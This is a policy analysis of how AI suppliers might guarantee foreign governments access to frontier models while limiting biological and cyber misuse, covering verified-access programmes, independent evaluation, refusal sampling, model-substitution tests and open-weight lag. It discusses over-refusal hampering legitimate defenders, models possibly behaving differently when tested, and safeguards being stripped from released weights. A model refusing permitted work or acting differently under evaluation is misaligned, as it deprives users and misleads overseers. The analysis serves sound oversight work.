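Many modern medicines are proteins that attach to a chosen target in the body. Designing one involves predicting how a change in the protein's sequence will change what it does. The same skill might help someone make a harmful protein or alter a virus, and this harmful work can look like drug design for much of the process.

OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind is a family of models for life-science research, and *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) shows how much the categories overlap. It lists medicinal chemistry under beneficial capabilities. Its tests for biological and chemical risk include ones on packaging AAV shells, on the protein SHP2, and on how coronaviruses enter cells. Gene therapies use AAV, a virus, to carry DNA into patients' cells, and cancer researchers are trying to block SHP2, a human protein, with drugs. A gene-therapy company would want a model that scores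 highly on AAV packaging, but OpenAI has to treat a high score as a possible warning.

Withholding specialised biology models would not separate the two uses. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers a general-purpose model, the kind a ministry might use to draft letters. The model excelled at running protein-design workflows and reproducing published biological AI tools. If the recipient received that model under Annex B but not the specialised tools withheld under Annex C, it might be able to rebuild some of them.

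The benefits and dangers are also hard to measure. *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*, OpenAI's account of an earlier protein model, cautions that computer tests in this field are often of limited value because it is unclear whether better scores mean better results in the real world. Researchers can find out by making and testing the protein if it is a medicine, but nobody should do that with a weapon. The parties would therefore have to set their limits on less evidence than they have for hacking, where testers can try an attack safely on a simulated network.

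A rule for protein design probably has to depend on who is asking and what the protein is for. It could give access to laboratories with registered projects and require a person to review any request involving a listed toxin or virus. It can also rely on checks outside the model, because someone has to order the DNA and make the protein before a design can be used. An agreement that opens protein design to a recipient's laboratories might reasonably require the recipient's DNA suppliers to screen orders.

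### Flaws in a hospital's software

A hospital's defenders and attackers both start by searching its software for flaws. Their work seems to differ only after they find one, when defenders write a patch and attackers write a program to exploit the flaw.

An annex could therefore allow people to find and fix flaws but not build attacks. This would cover a lot of useful work, but it would also hamper good defenders, who often build a working attack to prove that a flaw is serious and that the repair works. The open-source maintainers swamped by unchecked findings after Project Glasswing had reason to want that proof.

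OpenAI's cyber programme, Daybreak, has two levels of access for approved users, which differ greatly in what they allow. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often OpenAI's models completed advanced requests, such as chaining several flaws into one attack or getting around a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent for ordinary users and 2 per cent for users with the lower level, Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model available through the higher level, Daybreak Red, completed 95 per cent. The previous specialised model had completed 57.3 per cent, and security researchers had complained about its refusals.

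A request counts as completed here if the model responded to it, whether or not the answer worked. Blue also removes the server-side filters that block some routine defensive tasks, so it is more useful than half a percentage point suggests. But verification at the lower level would change almost nothing for a hospital that wants to test its defences properly.

These percentages don't measure how well the AI system separates attackers from defenders. A refusal rate of 98.5 per cent is good if the requests come from thieves but bad if they come from hospital staff, and both groups may send identical prompts. To tell them apart, the developer has to use evidence from outside the conversation, such as proof of who the person is and who owns the computer system they are asking about.

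Skilled public agencies have done well with fuller access. According to *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (Zorz, 2026), the Polish response team CERT Polska used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in the operating system of a widely sold brand of network equipment. Its researchers checked the findings on real systems and later confirmed that the manufacturer's fixes stopped the attacks they had seen. The European Union's cyber agency, ENISA, and the EU institutions' response team used several companies' models to review 27 software projects. Maintainers confirmed 95 per cent of the 88 possible flaws they assessed.

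### Getting on the list

Verified access depends on who the user is rather than on what they request. OpenAI's programmes are the best-documented examples, and a supplier drafting an agreement might simply refer to them.

Organisations applying to join Daybreak describe their security work and prove their identity. OpenAI says it also considers risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Governments have a separate application, and individuals can apply only for the lower level. Approved users may work on systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and may not share their access with customers or other outsiders. OpenAI's form, *Request Daybreak Access*, says this vetting is "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

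A foreign government can qualify. Zorz lists Ukraine's digital ministry, France's cyber agency and national agencies in Germany and Poland among those with access, and NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month. All are American allies or partners. Ukraine's access is for defending civilian infrastructure, which makes it a small example of a domain rule. When OpenAI announced the offer, it said Ukraine's response team had handled nearly 6,000 incidents in 2025, including attacks on hospital systems.

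Which governments get access still depends on each company. In May 2026, Cyber Daily reported that OpenAI had offered its model to the European Commission, while Anthropic had met with the Commission four or five times but had not yet discussed access to Mythos.

A foreign hospital's position is less certain. It could apply as an organisation, but a small one may have no security team to describe on the form. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for defenders with few resources, and lists health systems among the intended beneficiaries. The money goes first to the United States, where public hospitals may eventually benefit through a body that already shares threat information with them. OpenAI said in September that it intended to extend the model to partner countries within weeks, but it did not promise any particular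 country a share.

The hospital may not need its own account. Under Daybreak's terms, a national agency could not pass its access to the hospital, but it could test the hospital's systems with permission. This seems to suit most recipients better, since it gives the sensitive tools to one competent team. The team would need enough staff to test all the hospitals.

For biology, the lists began with large companies and have since widened. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) named Amgen, Moderna, Thermo Fisher and the Allen Institute among the first organisations eligible for GPT-Rosalind. OpenAI required applicants to do legitimate research or work on improving health, and to have strong security and governance. In September it opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide, and said in *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026) that those organisations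 would keep getting new Rosalind models. Academic laboratories can apply for sponsored access, and *Rosalind Biodefense Program* offers public-health teams and others free use for work such as disease surveillance and vaccine development.

A teaching hospital with a research laboratory, or a health ministry's epidemic unit, would have a plausible case under those criteria. A district hospital that only treats patients would have a weaker case, but also less need for the specialised model. Its problem is the ordinary model's refusals, and it would need a better screen to reduce them.

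None of these programmes guarantees access. According to OpenAI's help page on Daybreak, a contract or purchase does not by itself secure admission. The terms also change with each model. At the end of November 2026, Daybreak Blue gave users relaxed safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol but not on the newer GPT-6.2 Sol, for which they needed the higher level, Red. If OpenAI later relaxes the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Sol for Blue as well, Blue users will in effect have faced a time delay for cyber work. An agreement that promised only "Daybreak Blue or its equivalent" would let the supplier decide what access that included.

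### What works over a network and what works for weights

When the recipient uses a model over a network, the supplier can combine all of these methods. It can leave hazardous text out of training, suppress some of what remains, screen requests and give verified users more. Biology separates fairly well this way, because much of the danger lies in specialised knowledge that most users never need. Hacking separates poorly by subject and somewhat better by user. A specimen clause for network access might read:

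> 1. For the tasks in Annex B, the Supplier shall give the Recipient access to each model on its commercial release.
>
> 2. The Supplier may screen requests involving the skills in Annex C. In each official language of the Recipient, the screen shall block no more than one in a hundred of the legitimate requests in the agreed test set. The screen shall also meet the limits on harmful help in Annex C.
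>
> 3. The Recipient may nominate laboratories and security teams for fuller access to current models. The Supplier shall admit each one within thirty days or give written reasons for refusing.
>
> 4. A nominated security team may use a model on the systems of any hospital or public body that authorises it.

The one-in-a-hundred limit is a starting point for negotiation, and the supplier may be unable to meet both limits in paragraph 2 for some skills. It should then have to move those skills to the nominated teams, so that somebody in the country can use them. The parties would also need to negotiate privacy, because Daybreak approval does not exempt a user from data retention. A hospital would have to keep patients' details out of its security work or agree separate terms.

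When the supplier hands over the weights, most of these safeguards disappear, because the recipient can remove the refusals and the supplier keeps the classifiers and the list of verified users. Unlearning can wear off during ordinary further training. Filtering the training data is the only one of these methods with good evidence that it lasts, and that evidence comes from small models and one area of biology. A supplier might rely on filtering for a modest medical model, preferably after testers have tried hard to restore the missing knowledge. Relying on it alone would be reckless for a frontier model that could help with a pandemic virus, and it offers almost no protection against hacking.

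The supplier can also hand over the weights of a narrow model, such as one trained only to read X-rays, because such a model has little dangerous ability to remove. For the weights of a general-purpose model, the agreement should use a capability ceiling instead.

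## Checking that the supplier keeps to the rule

However the parties write the limit, the recipient can check some of the supplier's promises itself and has to rely on other people for the rest. A hospital, for example, can see when a model refuses its question, but not whether a model it has never used could help someone make a virus, or on what day the supplier's engineers began using next year's version.

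| Design | What must be true | Who can observe it | Evidence of a breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability ceiling | Every withheld model is over the line | The supplier, and anyone it allows to test the model | Outside testers place the model under the line |
| Capability ceiling | The recipient has every released model that is under the line | Anyone who can compare the two lists | A model is on sale elsewhere, with no finding against it |
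| Time delay | The delay began on the right day | Everyone, for a public sale; the supplier, for internal use | Access logs or a partner's records show earlier use |
| Time delay | The model arrives on time with the promised tools and limits | The recipient | A missing model, or one too restricted to use |
| Domain rule | The model answers permitted requests | The recipient | Too many refusals in a fair sample |
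| Domain rule | The safeguards stop forbidden help | The supplier and specialist testers | Testers obtain the help |
| All three | The model delivered is the one promised | The supplier; the recipient in part | Its answers differ from those of a trusted copy |

The recipient can check most of a domain rule by using the model it has. A ceiling is the hardest rule to check, because the recipient doesn't have the model in dispute.

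### Evidence that nobody wants to share

Suppose the supplier withholds a model on the grounds that it can guide a small team through making a pandemic virus. The most convincing evidence of this ability would be the guidance itself, which the ceiling exists to keep from spreading. A test score would be safer to share, but the recipient couldn't tell an honest score from an invented one. If the recipient's scientists tried the model themselves, they would have the access that the ceiling denies them, even if only for a few days.

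The parties could instead let an outside body see the evidence and publish only its verdict. METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is a good test of that idea, although it covered the pace of research, not weapons. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR placed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

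Access of this kind can reveal that a published statement is accurate but unhelpful. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just under two and described a figure above two as plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. A recipient would want the same check if a supplier announced that a model was "over the threshold" when its tests had put the model barely over.

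METR has also disagreed publicly with Anthropic. In its May 2026 review of an earlier risk report, METR wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

Because of the redactions already mentioned, the public had to take much of the November assessment on trust. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could publish its main conclusions, disclose that there were redactions, and say whether a finding depended on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing items included key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

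Anthropic controlled the scope as well. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR reached a conclusion. METR worked from records and interviews, and Brinsa reports that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. Records and interviews may be enough to estimate a rate of progress, but an evaluator applying a capability ceiling would need to use the model, as SecureBio did when it tested GPT-6.2 Astra with some safeguards off.

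### A verdict the recipient can believe

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, the chair of a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic for the full METR report without redactions. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on 4 December because the missing material was commercially sensitive. White accepted that the refusal made METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), in a reply with the same title, asked the same day for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that the committee could keep the material confidential, so a good reason not to publish it did not justify withholding it from the committee.

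Britain is a close American ally, and its AI Security Institute already works with Anthropic. A recipient with neither advantage would presumably do worse than Britain if it waited for a dispute before asking for evidence, so before signing it should negotiate the right to see that evidence.

On 15 October, three weeks before METR published the assessment, Anthropic announced tighter limits on its power to redact the work of a METR team embedded in its offices. The team's six members use company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Sizov (2026) reports in the Ukrainian article *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот»* that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish and may demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture. METR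 may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. These terms are a much better model for an access agreement than the right to remove anything non-public.

An evaluator should also have to judge what the supplier leaves out of its case altogether. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February report had no specific redactions that Anthropic wanted comments on, but relied substantially on non-public evidence. METR did not review whether it was appropriate to leave that evidence out.

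Checking also depends on the evaluator's independence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. METR took no payment for the November work, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. An agreement can remove some of that pressure by paying the evaluator from a joint fund and giving it a right of entry that doesn't depend on the company's goodwill.

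The evaluator will also become a target for thieves. METR's *Updates* records two attacks in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A body holding test results on biological weapons would need stronger protection than most research nonprofits have.

A specimen clause might read:

> (1) When the Supplier withholds a model under Annex A, it shall give the Evaluator access to the model, with and without its safeguards, and all the Supplier's own test results. (2) The Evaluator shall publish whether the model exceeds the threshold, by how much, which tests it used and how confident it is. (3) The Supplier may remove only details that would help someone cause serious harm or copy the model. The Evaluator shall state whether each removal was justified and whether the verdict depends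 on the removed details. (4) If the Supplier refuses or ends the Evaluator's access, it shall pay the compensation in Schedule 4 until the Evaluator has finished.

Paragraph 4 uses money because the obvious alternative, delivering an unexamined model as if it were safe, could put a dangerous model in circulation over a procedural dispute. The margin in paragraph 2 might have to be approximate if an exact figure would reveal too much.

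### Testing by governments

Government institutes have secure buildings and cleared staff, and some already test unreleased models. In a written answer to the UK Parliament, *USA* (2026), a British minister said on 3 December that the AI Security Institute continued to test the world's most capable models before deployment and would publish details of new international technical standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. Common standards would matter to a capability ceiling because whether testers find that a model exceeds it depends partly on how hard they try.

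An institute in a third country could act as the evaluator, but its access may depend on the supplier's government, so the agreement would have to bind that government too. The US government, for example, asked developers not to give the British institute access to unreleased models, then reportedly dropped the request in October.

Joint testing with the recipient's own scientists should make the verdict easier for the recipient to believe, but those scientists may learn how to get the dangerous help. To limit this risk, the recipient's staff could draw the questions at random from an approved set, watch the test run and see the scores, while the institute's cleared staff read the answers. Many recipients have few people qualified even for that role, and might prefer to nominate an institute they trust.

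A recipient can also check the institute's testing on a model it already has. The institute would run its full procedure on an open-weight model and publish the scores, and the recipient's scientists would repeat the less hazardous parts themselves. If the two sets of results agree, the recipient has some reason to trust the institute's scores for the withheld model. Those scores could still be wrong, because models may behave differently when tested.

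### Dates in public and in company records

Applying a time delay doesn't require judging how dangerous a model is, but someone has to confirm when the delay began. The public can see when a company announces, sells and retires a model. Only the company's records show when training ended and when staff first used the model. A selected partner given early access knows the date it got that access, but may have signed a confidentiality agreement.

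The longer delay clause given earlier starts the delay at first outside use or ninety days after staff begin using the model for ordinary work, whichever is earlier. If staff adopt a model on 1 March and the supplier first sells it on 1 September, the delay should begin on 30 May. If the supplier falsely reports that ordinary use began on 1 June, the delay begins on 30 August, and the recipient waits three extra months without any public sign of a breach.

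METR's work at Anthropic suggests that an outside body can find such dates. Brinsa calls the day a model became available to most employees one of the most useful dates in the assessment, because it let METR place models Anthropic never released on the same timeline as public ones. An auditor could check the supplier's claim about 1 June against account permissions, computing bills and the dates on internal messages. These checks are much less intrusive than examining what the model can do.

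The supplier could make the auditor's job easier by registering each model when its staff start using it. It would give a third party a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file, and the third party would record the date. The hash reveals nothing useful about the model. If a model later went on sale with no earlier entry in the register, the recipient would have reason to ask why. Developers usually keep training a model between internal use and sale, so the supplier would also have to register later versions and state which model each came from.

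### Sampling for refusals

Under a domain rule, the recipient can gather its own evidence of whether the supplier complies. The specimen clause allowed the supplier's screen to block no more than one in a hundred legitimate requests, and the recipient can test this by sending legitimate requests and counting how many are blocked.

The recipient needs a fairly large sample. Suppose its doctors send 1,000 legitimate requests. At the permitted rate of 1 per cent, the screen would block about ten, though chance would push the number to sixteen or more about one time in twenty. The recipient could therefore complain at sixteen or more. If the true rate were 2 per cent, this test would catch the breach about 85 per cent of the time. With only 100 requests and a complaint at four or more, it would catch the same breach about one time in seven.

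The clause also applied the limit separately to each official language, so each needs its own sample. A state that runs the 1,000-request test in five languages has up to a 23 per cent chance of at least one false alarm even if the supplier is at the limit in all of them, since 1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.23. A single bad result should therefore lead to a second sample before anyone claims compensation.

If the supplier has seen every request in the agreed test set, it can adjust the screen to pass those requests while still blocking similar ones. The recipient should keep part of the set secret and replace it regularly. It could also draw requests at random from its hospitals' real use, remove the patients' details, and have doctors from both sides decide which were legitimate. The doctors should not know which requests the screen blocked.

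A model can also answer a permitted question badly without refusing it. To detect this, the recipient can compare the quality of its answers with those a commercial customer gets to the same questions. The agreement also requires the screen to stop harmful help. The parties should leave checking this to the institute, because the recipient's staff would have to try to obtain such help to test the screen.

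### Whether it is the same model

All three designs fail if the supplier delivers a different model from the one it promised. It might do so to save money, for example by serving a quantised version, which stores the model's numbers less precisely and costs less to run, or because it wants the recipient to have something weaker. If the supplier delivers the weights, the recipient can easily check them by comparing the file's hash with the hash of the model that the evaluator tested.

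A recipient that uses a model over a network sees only its answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a statistical test of whether those answers match a trusted copy's. The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to the trusted copy, collecting several answers to each because models answer with some randomness, and calculates how much the two sets of answers differ. The tester can then shuffle the answers between the sets many times and recalculate the difference each time. If the real difference is larger than 95 per cent of the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. To try out such tests, Gao and colleagues assembled a million answers from five models, including quantised and watermarked versions.

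An honest supplier can fail this kind of test because its service may add standing instructions to each prompt or use a different randomness setting, which changes the answers but not the model. A supplier that switches models only occasionally is also harder to catch. *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses both problems by measuring how surprising each answer would be from the claimed model, allowing for legitimate settings. On 26 honest services, its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 per cent. When a dishonest service answered a tenth of requests with another model, the method detected this at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of the 16 settings tested. Rival tests that made the same allowance never detected it with 200 requests.

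These error rates are good enough for a first warning. At the highest false-alarm rate, a recipient that tested an honest supplier every month would have about a 58 per cent chance of accusing it at least once in a year. But a supplier that replaced a tenth of the answers would have at most about a 3 per cent chance of passing three tests in a row, if each test caught it 69 per cent of the time and the results were independent.

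More of the model outputs that matter are now actions, such as opening a file or searching a database. *AgentProv* (2026) compares which tools models choose, because a text-based test can falsely accuse an honest provider. It told the models apart in all 630 pairs tested. A method that labelled every pair as different would get the same result, so a drafter should also ask for the false-alarm rate.

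A supplier might also recognise the test. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that if an auditor's questions look unusual, a dishonest provider can send them to the right model and everything else to a cheaper one. Test questions should therefore look like the ministry's ordinary work and come from ordinary accounts.

Much of this research uses open-weight models, where anyone can download a trusted copy. For a closed model, the recipient would need reference answers from the evaluator or a commercial customer elsewhere. Under a time delay, somebody could record the model's answers when it first went on sale and compare them with the delivered version's answers a year later. The supplier should have repaired its safeguards in the meantime, so the questions would have to avoid subjects that the repairs affect. Tests based only on output or style are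 often easy to defeat, so *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) tries using the summaries of a model's reasoning that some commercial services provide.

### Proof instead of statistics

Cryptography could eventually replace most of this guesswork. FlashProve, a prototype described in Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), lets a supplier commit to a model and then prove that a given answer came from it without revealing the weights. Anthropic thinks such proofs could also help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

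*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test of the prototype on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters. Preparing the model takes about 39 minutes, and one preparation covers roughly 16 million requests. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes up about 19 megabytes, and the recipient can check it in about 17 seconds. The supplier does most of the work, because answering with a proof takes about 72 times as much computing as answering without one, and about 94 times under the heaviest load tested.

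That rules out proving every answer, but the recipient can check a random sample. If the supplier replaced one answer in ten, proofs for 44 randomly chosen answers would have a 99 per cent chance of exposing it, since 0.9⁴⁴ is about 0.01. Each proof takes 72 times as much computing as an ordinary answer, so the 44 proofs would take as much as some 3,200 ordinary answers, which is very little for a national service. The recipient would have to choose the 44 after receiving the answers, and the supplier would have to keep whatever it needed to prove them.

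A valid proof shows only that the answer came from the model the supplier committed to. To know that this is the model the evaluator tested, the recipient needs the evaluator to confirm the commitment. The system itself may also contain mistakes, and Anthropic does not promise that the published paper, the formally checked protocol and the running code all match.

### Stopping the recipient from passing access on

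The supplier also has to check for resale, because a ceiling or a delay is of little use if an official in one recipient state sells access to a buyer in another. Britain's cyber agency has already found attackers using models through illegal resellers.

When the recipient uses a model over a network, the supplier can see how many requests each account sends, when and from where. If a tax office suddenly starts sending requests all night about foreign power stations, the supplier should phone the office. Suspending accounts automatically would be a mistake, though, because resellers are presumably rare. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 accounts resell access, and that a detector flags 90 per cent of those and 1 per cent of honest ones. It will flag 90 resellers and 999 honest users.

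The supplier can also buy from suspected resellers to check whether they are selling what they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) compared three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models, with the official versions. On mathematics and science questions, the answers that one service sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini were statistically different from the real models' answers. A supplier should therefore establish that a reseller has its model before accusing a recipient of leaking it. To identify the recipient, it could have each country's service give a different harmless reply to certain obscure questions, then ask the reseller those questions.

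If the supplier hands over the weights, it sees none of this use. A model the size of Llama 4 Maverick, stored at one byte per parameter, takes up about 400 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. The supplier could make small changes to each recipient's copy so that a leaked file would identify the recipient it came from, but further training might obscure those changes, and tracing a leak doesn't get the file back. Inspecting the recipient's data centre would help more, if inspectors could check who had copied the weights and how.

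Few governments will let a foreign company read their ministries' prompts to look for resellers. The supplier could send its list of suspicious accounts to an agency in the recipient state, which would read the records and report to the Joint Panel. The evaluator would check a random sample. If the agency confirmed that someone had sold access, the supplier would close that account. It could restrict the whole country only if the government had taken part or had repeatedly failed to act, because otherwise one official's corruption could leave every hospital in the country without the model.

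## What recipient states will accept

A government deciding whether to sign an access guarantee will compare it with the alternatives, which are to download open-weight models, buy from a supplier in another country, or build its own. Signing rules out only the last, because a state that promises not to train frontier models can still download models or buy them from a second supplier. The guarantee is therefore worth only what it adds to the models the state could use anyway, discounted for the chance that the supplier breaks its word. A state that could never afford its own programme might give up that option for a small improvement, while India or France would want a good deal more.

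The agreement should say that adapting an open-weight model does not count as frontier development. Otherwise the recipient may unintentionally give up its fallback as well.

### How far behind the free models are

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. It scores models on an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day of the period, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. To account for uncertainty in the scores, it recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the test results. It counted the open model as level with an older leader if the open model scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations.

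That standard favours open models. The lag grew to six months when the open model's main score had to be higher than the older leader's. The average gap in scores was 8 points (90 per cent interval: 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch had previously estimated a lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

The true lag is probably longer. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on tests with private questions, perhaps because developers tune the models to public tests. It also notes that closed developers do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?* uses results from 17 benchmarks and puts the lag at four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten months on the private ones.

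Epoch's latest estimate of the lag behind closed models in cybersecurity is six to seven months. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on a cyber version of the index in October, between two closed models, GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). They warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

Government testers had found something similar in the summer with the previous model, GLM-5.2. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, put it four months behind on narrow cyber tasks and seven months behind on longer simulated attacks. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months for earlier open models. CAISI, its American counterpart, found that GLM-5.2 matched the cyber ability of a closed model released four months earlier and the overall ability of one released six months earlier.

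*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent figures, based on a different index of general ability. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed frontier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. A government that will not run a Chinese model in its ministries therefore faces about twice the lag of one that will.

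### A delay longer than the lag

If the delay is *L* months and open-weight models trail the frontier by *G* months, the recipient gets each level of ability *G − L* months before anyone can download it. If *L* is greater than *G*, an equally capable open-weight model can be downloaded before the delay ends.

| Estimate of the lag | 3-month delay | 6-month delay | 12-month delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
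| Best open model, December 2026 (3 months) | 0 | −3 | −9 |
| Epoch's average, January to May 2026 (4 months) | 1 | −2 | −8 |
| Best American open model, December 2026 (6 months) | 3 | 0 | −6 |
| Epoch's cyber estimate, October 2026 (6–7 months) | 3 to 4 | 0 to 1 | −6 to −5 |
| Private benchmarks (8–10 months) | 5 to 7 | 2 to 4 | −4 to −2 |

On every estimate, the twelve-month specimen clause would deliver models later than the recipient could download comparable ones. A six-month delay would give the recipient a modest advantage over downloading if the private benchmarks are the better guide, but none on Epoch's general average. Of the three delays, only the three-month one would never leave the recipient worse off than downloading.

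A model that arrives late can still be worth having. The supplier may offer hosting, tools and technical help that don't come with a downloaded open model, and a state with little hardware may not be able to run the best open models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip match the frontier within a year. For a ministry limited to such chips, the relevant lag may be closer to twelve months than to four. The ministry could instead rent a large open model from a cloud company, but it would then depend on that company and the government that regulates it.

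### A ceiling below what anyone can download

The same comparison limits how low a capability ceiling can be set. If Annex A set the ceiling at 155 on Epoch's cyber index, the supplier would have to withhold GPT-5.4, which scores 157, from a country whose residents can download GLM-5.3, which scores 160. A ceiling of 165 would still withhold GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which both score 171.

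Such a low ceiling could make the recipient less safe. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop attacks on software, so the state's programmers would be using a model with weaker protections than the one the supplier refused them. The ceiling would also do little to hinder criminals. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could take fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users and turn them into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

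Open models will eventually catch up with a fixed ceiling that starts above them. If the parties had set the ceiling at Astra's level when that model came out in September 2026, and open models had stayed six to seven months behind the frontier, anyone could download an equivalent by about March or April 2027. After that, the recipient would probably come to see the ceiling as a punishment. The specimen annex above avoids this problem for harms other than pandemic weapons, because it also compares each model with the best open one.

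### How chip controls could widen the lag

A supplier's government can make the guarantee more attractive by making the alternatives worse. An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in overseas data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all of that computing power. Zhipu had planned to release a much larger model, GLM-5.5, in November, but may now delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. The article relies on unnamed people familiar with the companies.

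Raschka's figures allow a rough estimate of the effect. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the frontier when its weights came out, and the lag grows by a day for every day without a better open model. If Moonshot were the only open developer and released a model 64 days behind the frontier every six months, the lag would rise from 64 days to about 247 between releases and average five months. With one release a year, the lag would peak at 429 days and average about eight months. A model supplied after a twelve-month delay would then be better than the newest open model only in the last two months before each release.

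Developers other than Moonshot also release open models, so the real lag should grow by less. Zhipu released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in late November, and the rule does not stop Amazon from publishing weights. But a company short of chips might also fall further behind with each model it does release.

A negotiator for the recipient would notice that the guarantee had become more valuable even though its terms were no more generous. Basing a long delay on these controls would also be risky, because the lag could shrink again if Chinese companies obtained enough chips elsewhere, while the delay would remain in the treaty.

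### What states accepted in the nuclear trade

The best evidence on how governments react to such limits comes from nuclear energy. In the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries promised not to build nuclear weapons. In return, Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination" and commits the parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge.

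The article does not mention enrichment, which turns natural uranium into reactor fuel and, if continued, into material for a bomb. Nor does it mention reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used fuel that can also be used in a bomb. The United States has long denied that the treaty creates a specific right to either technology, while Iran, Brazil and many other states hold that the treaty covers both.

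In 2004, President George W. Bush proposed that members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the main association of nuclear exporters, refuse to sell enrichment or reprocessing equipment to any state that did not already have a full-scale working plant. The ban would have permanently divided states by what they owned in 2004. Canada, which mines a great deal of uranium and wanted to keep the option of enriching it, was among the objectors. The group decides by consensus and never adopted the ban.

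Suppliers did not agree on criteria instead until 2011. A buyer now has to belong to the treaty, comply with its inspection agreement and accept stronger inspections, among other conditions. Each condition drew objections from states that expected to fail it. Brazil and Argentina had not accepted the stronger inspections, and the final text accommodates their joint inspection system. Turkey disliked earlier drafts that would have let suppliers consider factors such as stability in the buyer's region. India, which was outside the treaty, had won a broad exemption from the group's rules in 2008, and its officials protested that the new criteria took back part of it.

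Under the 2011 rules, suppliers should also sell enrichment plants as "black boxes", which the buyer can run but not copy. This is a severe restriction, but even the United States has accepted similar terms, for a plant in New Mexico that uses European centrifuges. That makes it much harder for other states to call the restriction discriminatory.

### The Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The United Arab Emirates is the closest nuclear precedent for a state that signs an access guarantee. In 2009 it banned enrichment and reprocessing by law and committed to the same ban in a cooperation agreement with the United States. A South Korean consortium then built four reactors at Barakah. All four have been running since 2024 and supply about a quarter of the country's electricity. The Emirates can also ask to renegotiate the agreement if the United States gives another Middle Eastern state more favourable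 terms.

Saudi Arabia has refused to follow the Emirati example. In January 2025 its energy minister said that the kingdom would enrich uranium and sell it. That November, the American and Saudi governments announced that they had finished negotiating a cooperation agreement, but by the start of 2026 the kingdom had not publicly promised to give up enrichment. Its rivalry with Iran, which had its own enrichment programme, probably influences its position more than the wording of any agreement. Even so, the Saudi position shows that one state's acceptance of terms does not mean the next will accept them, and a concession to the Saudis could reopen the Emirati deal.

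South Korea accepted a compromise. It wanted American consent to enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel, and in 2015 the two governments signed a twenty-year agreement that neither gave general consent nor ruled it out permanently, but set up a joint commission to consider it. The South Korean government got less than it had asked for, but it could tell voters that the question remained open.

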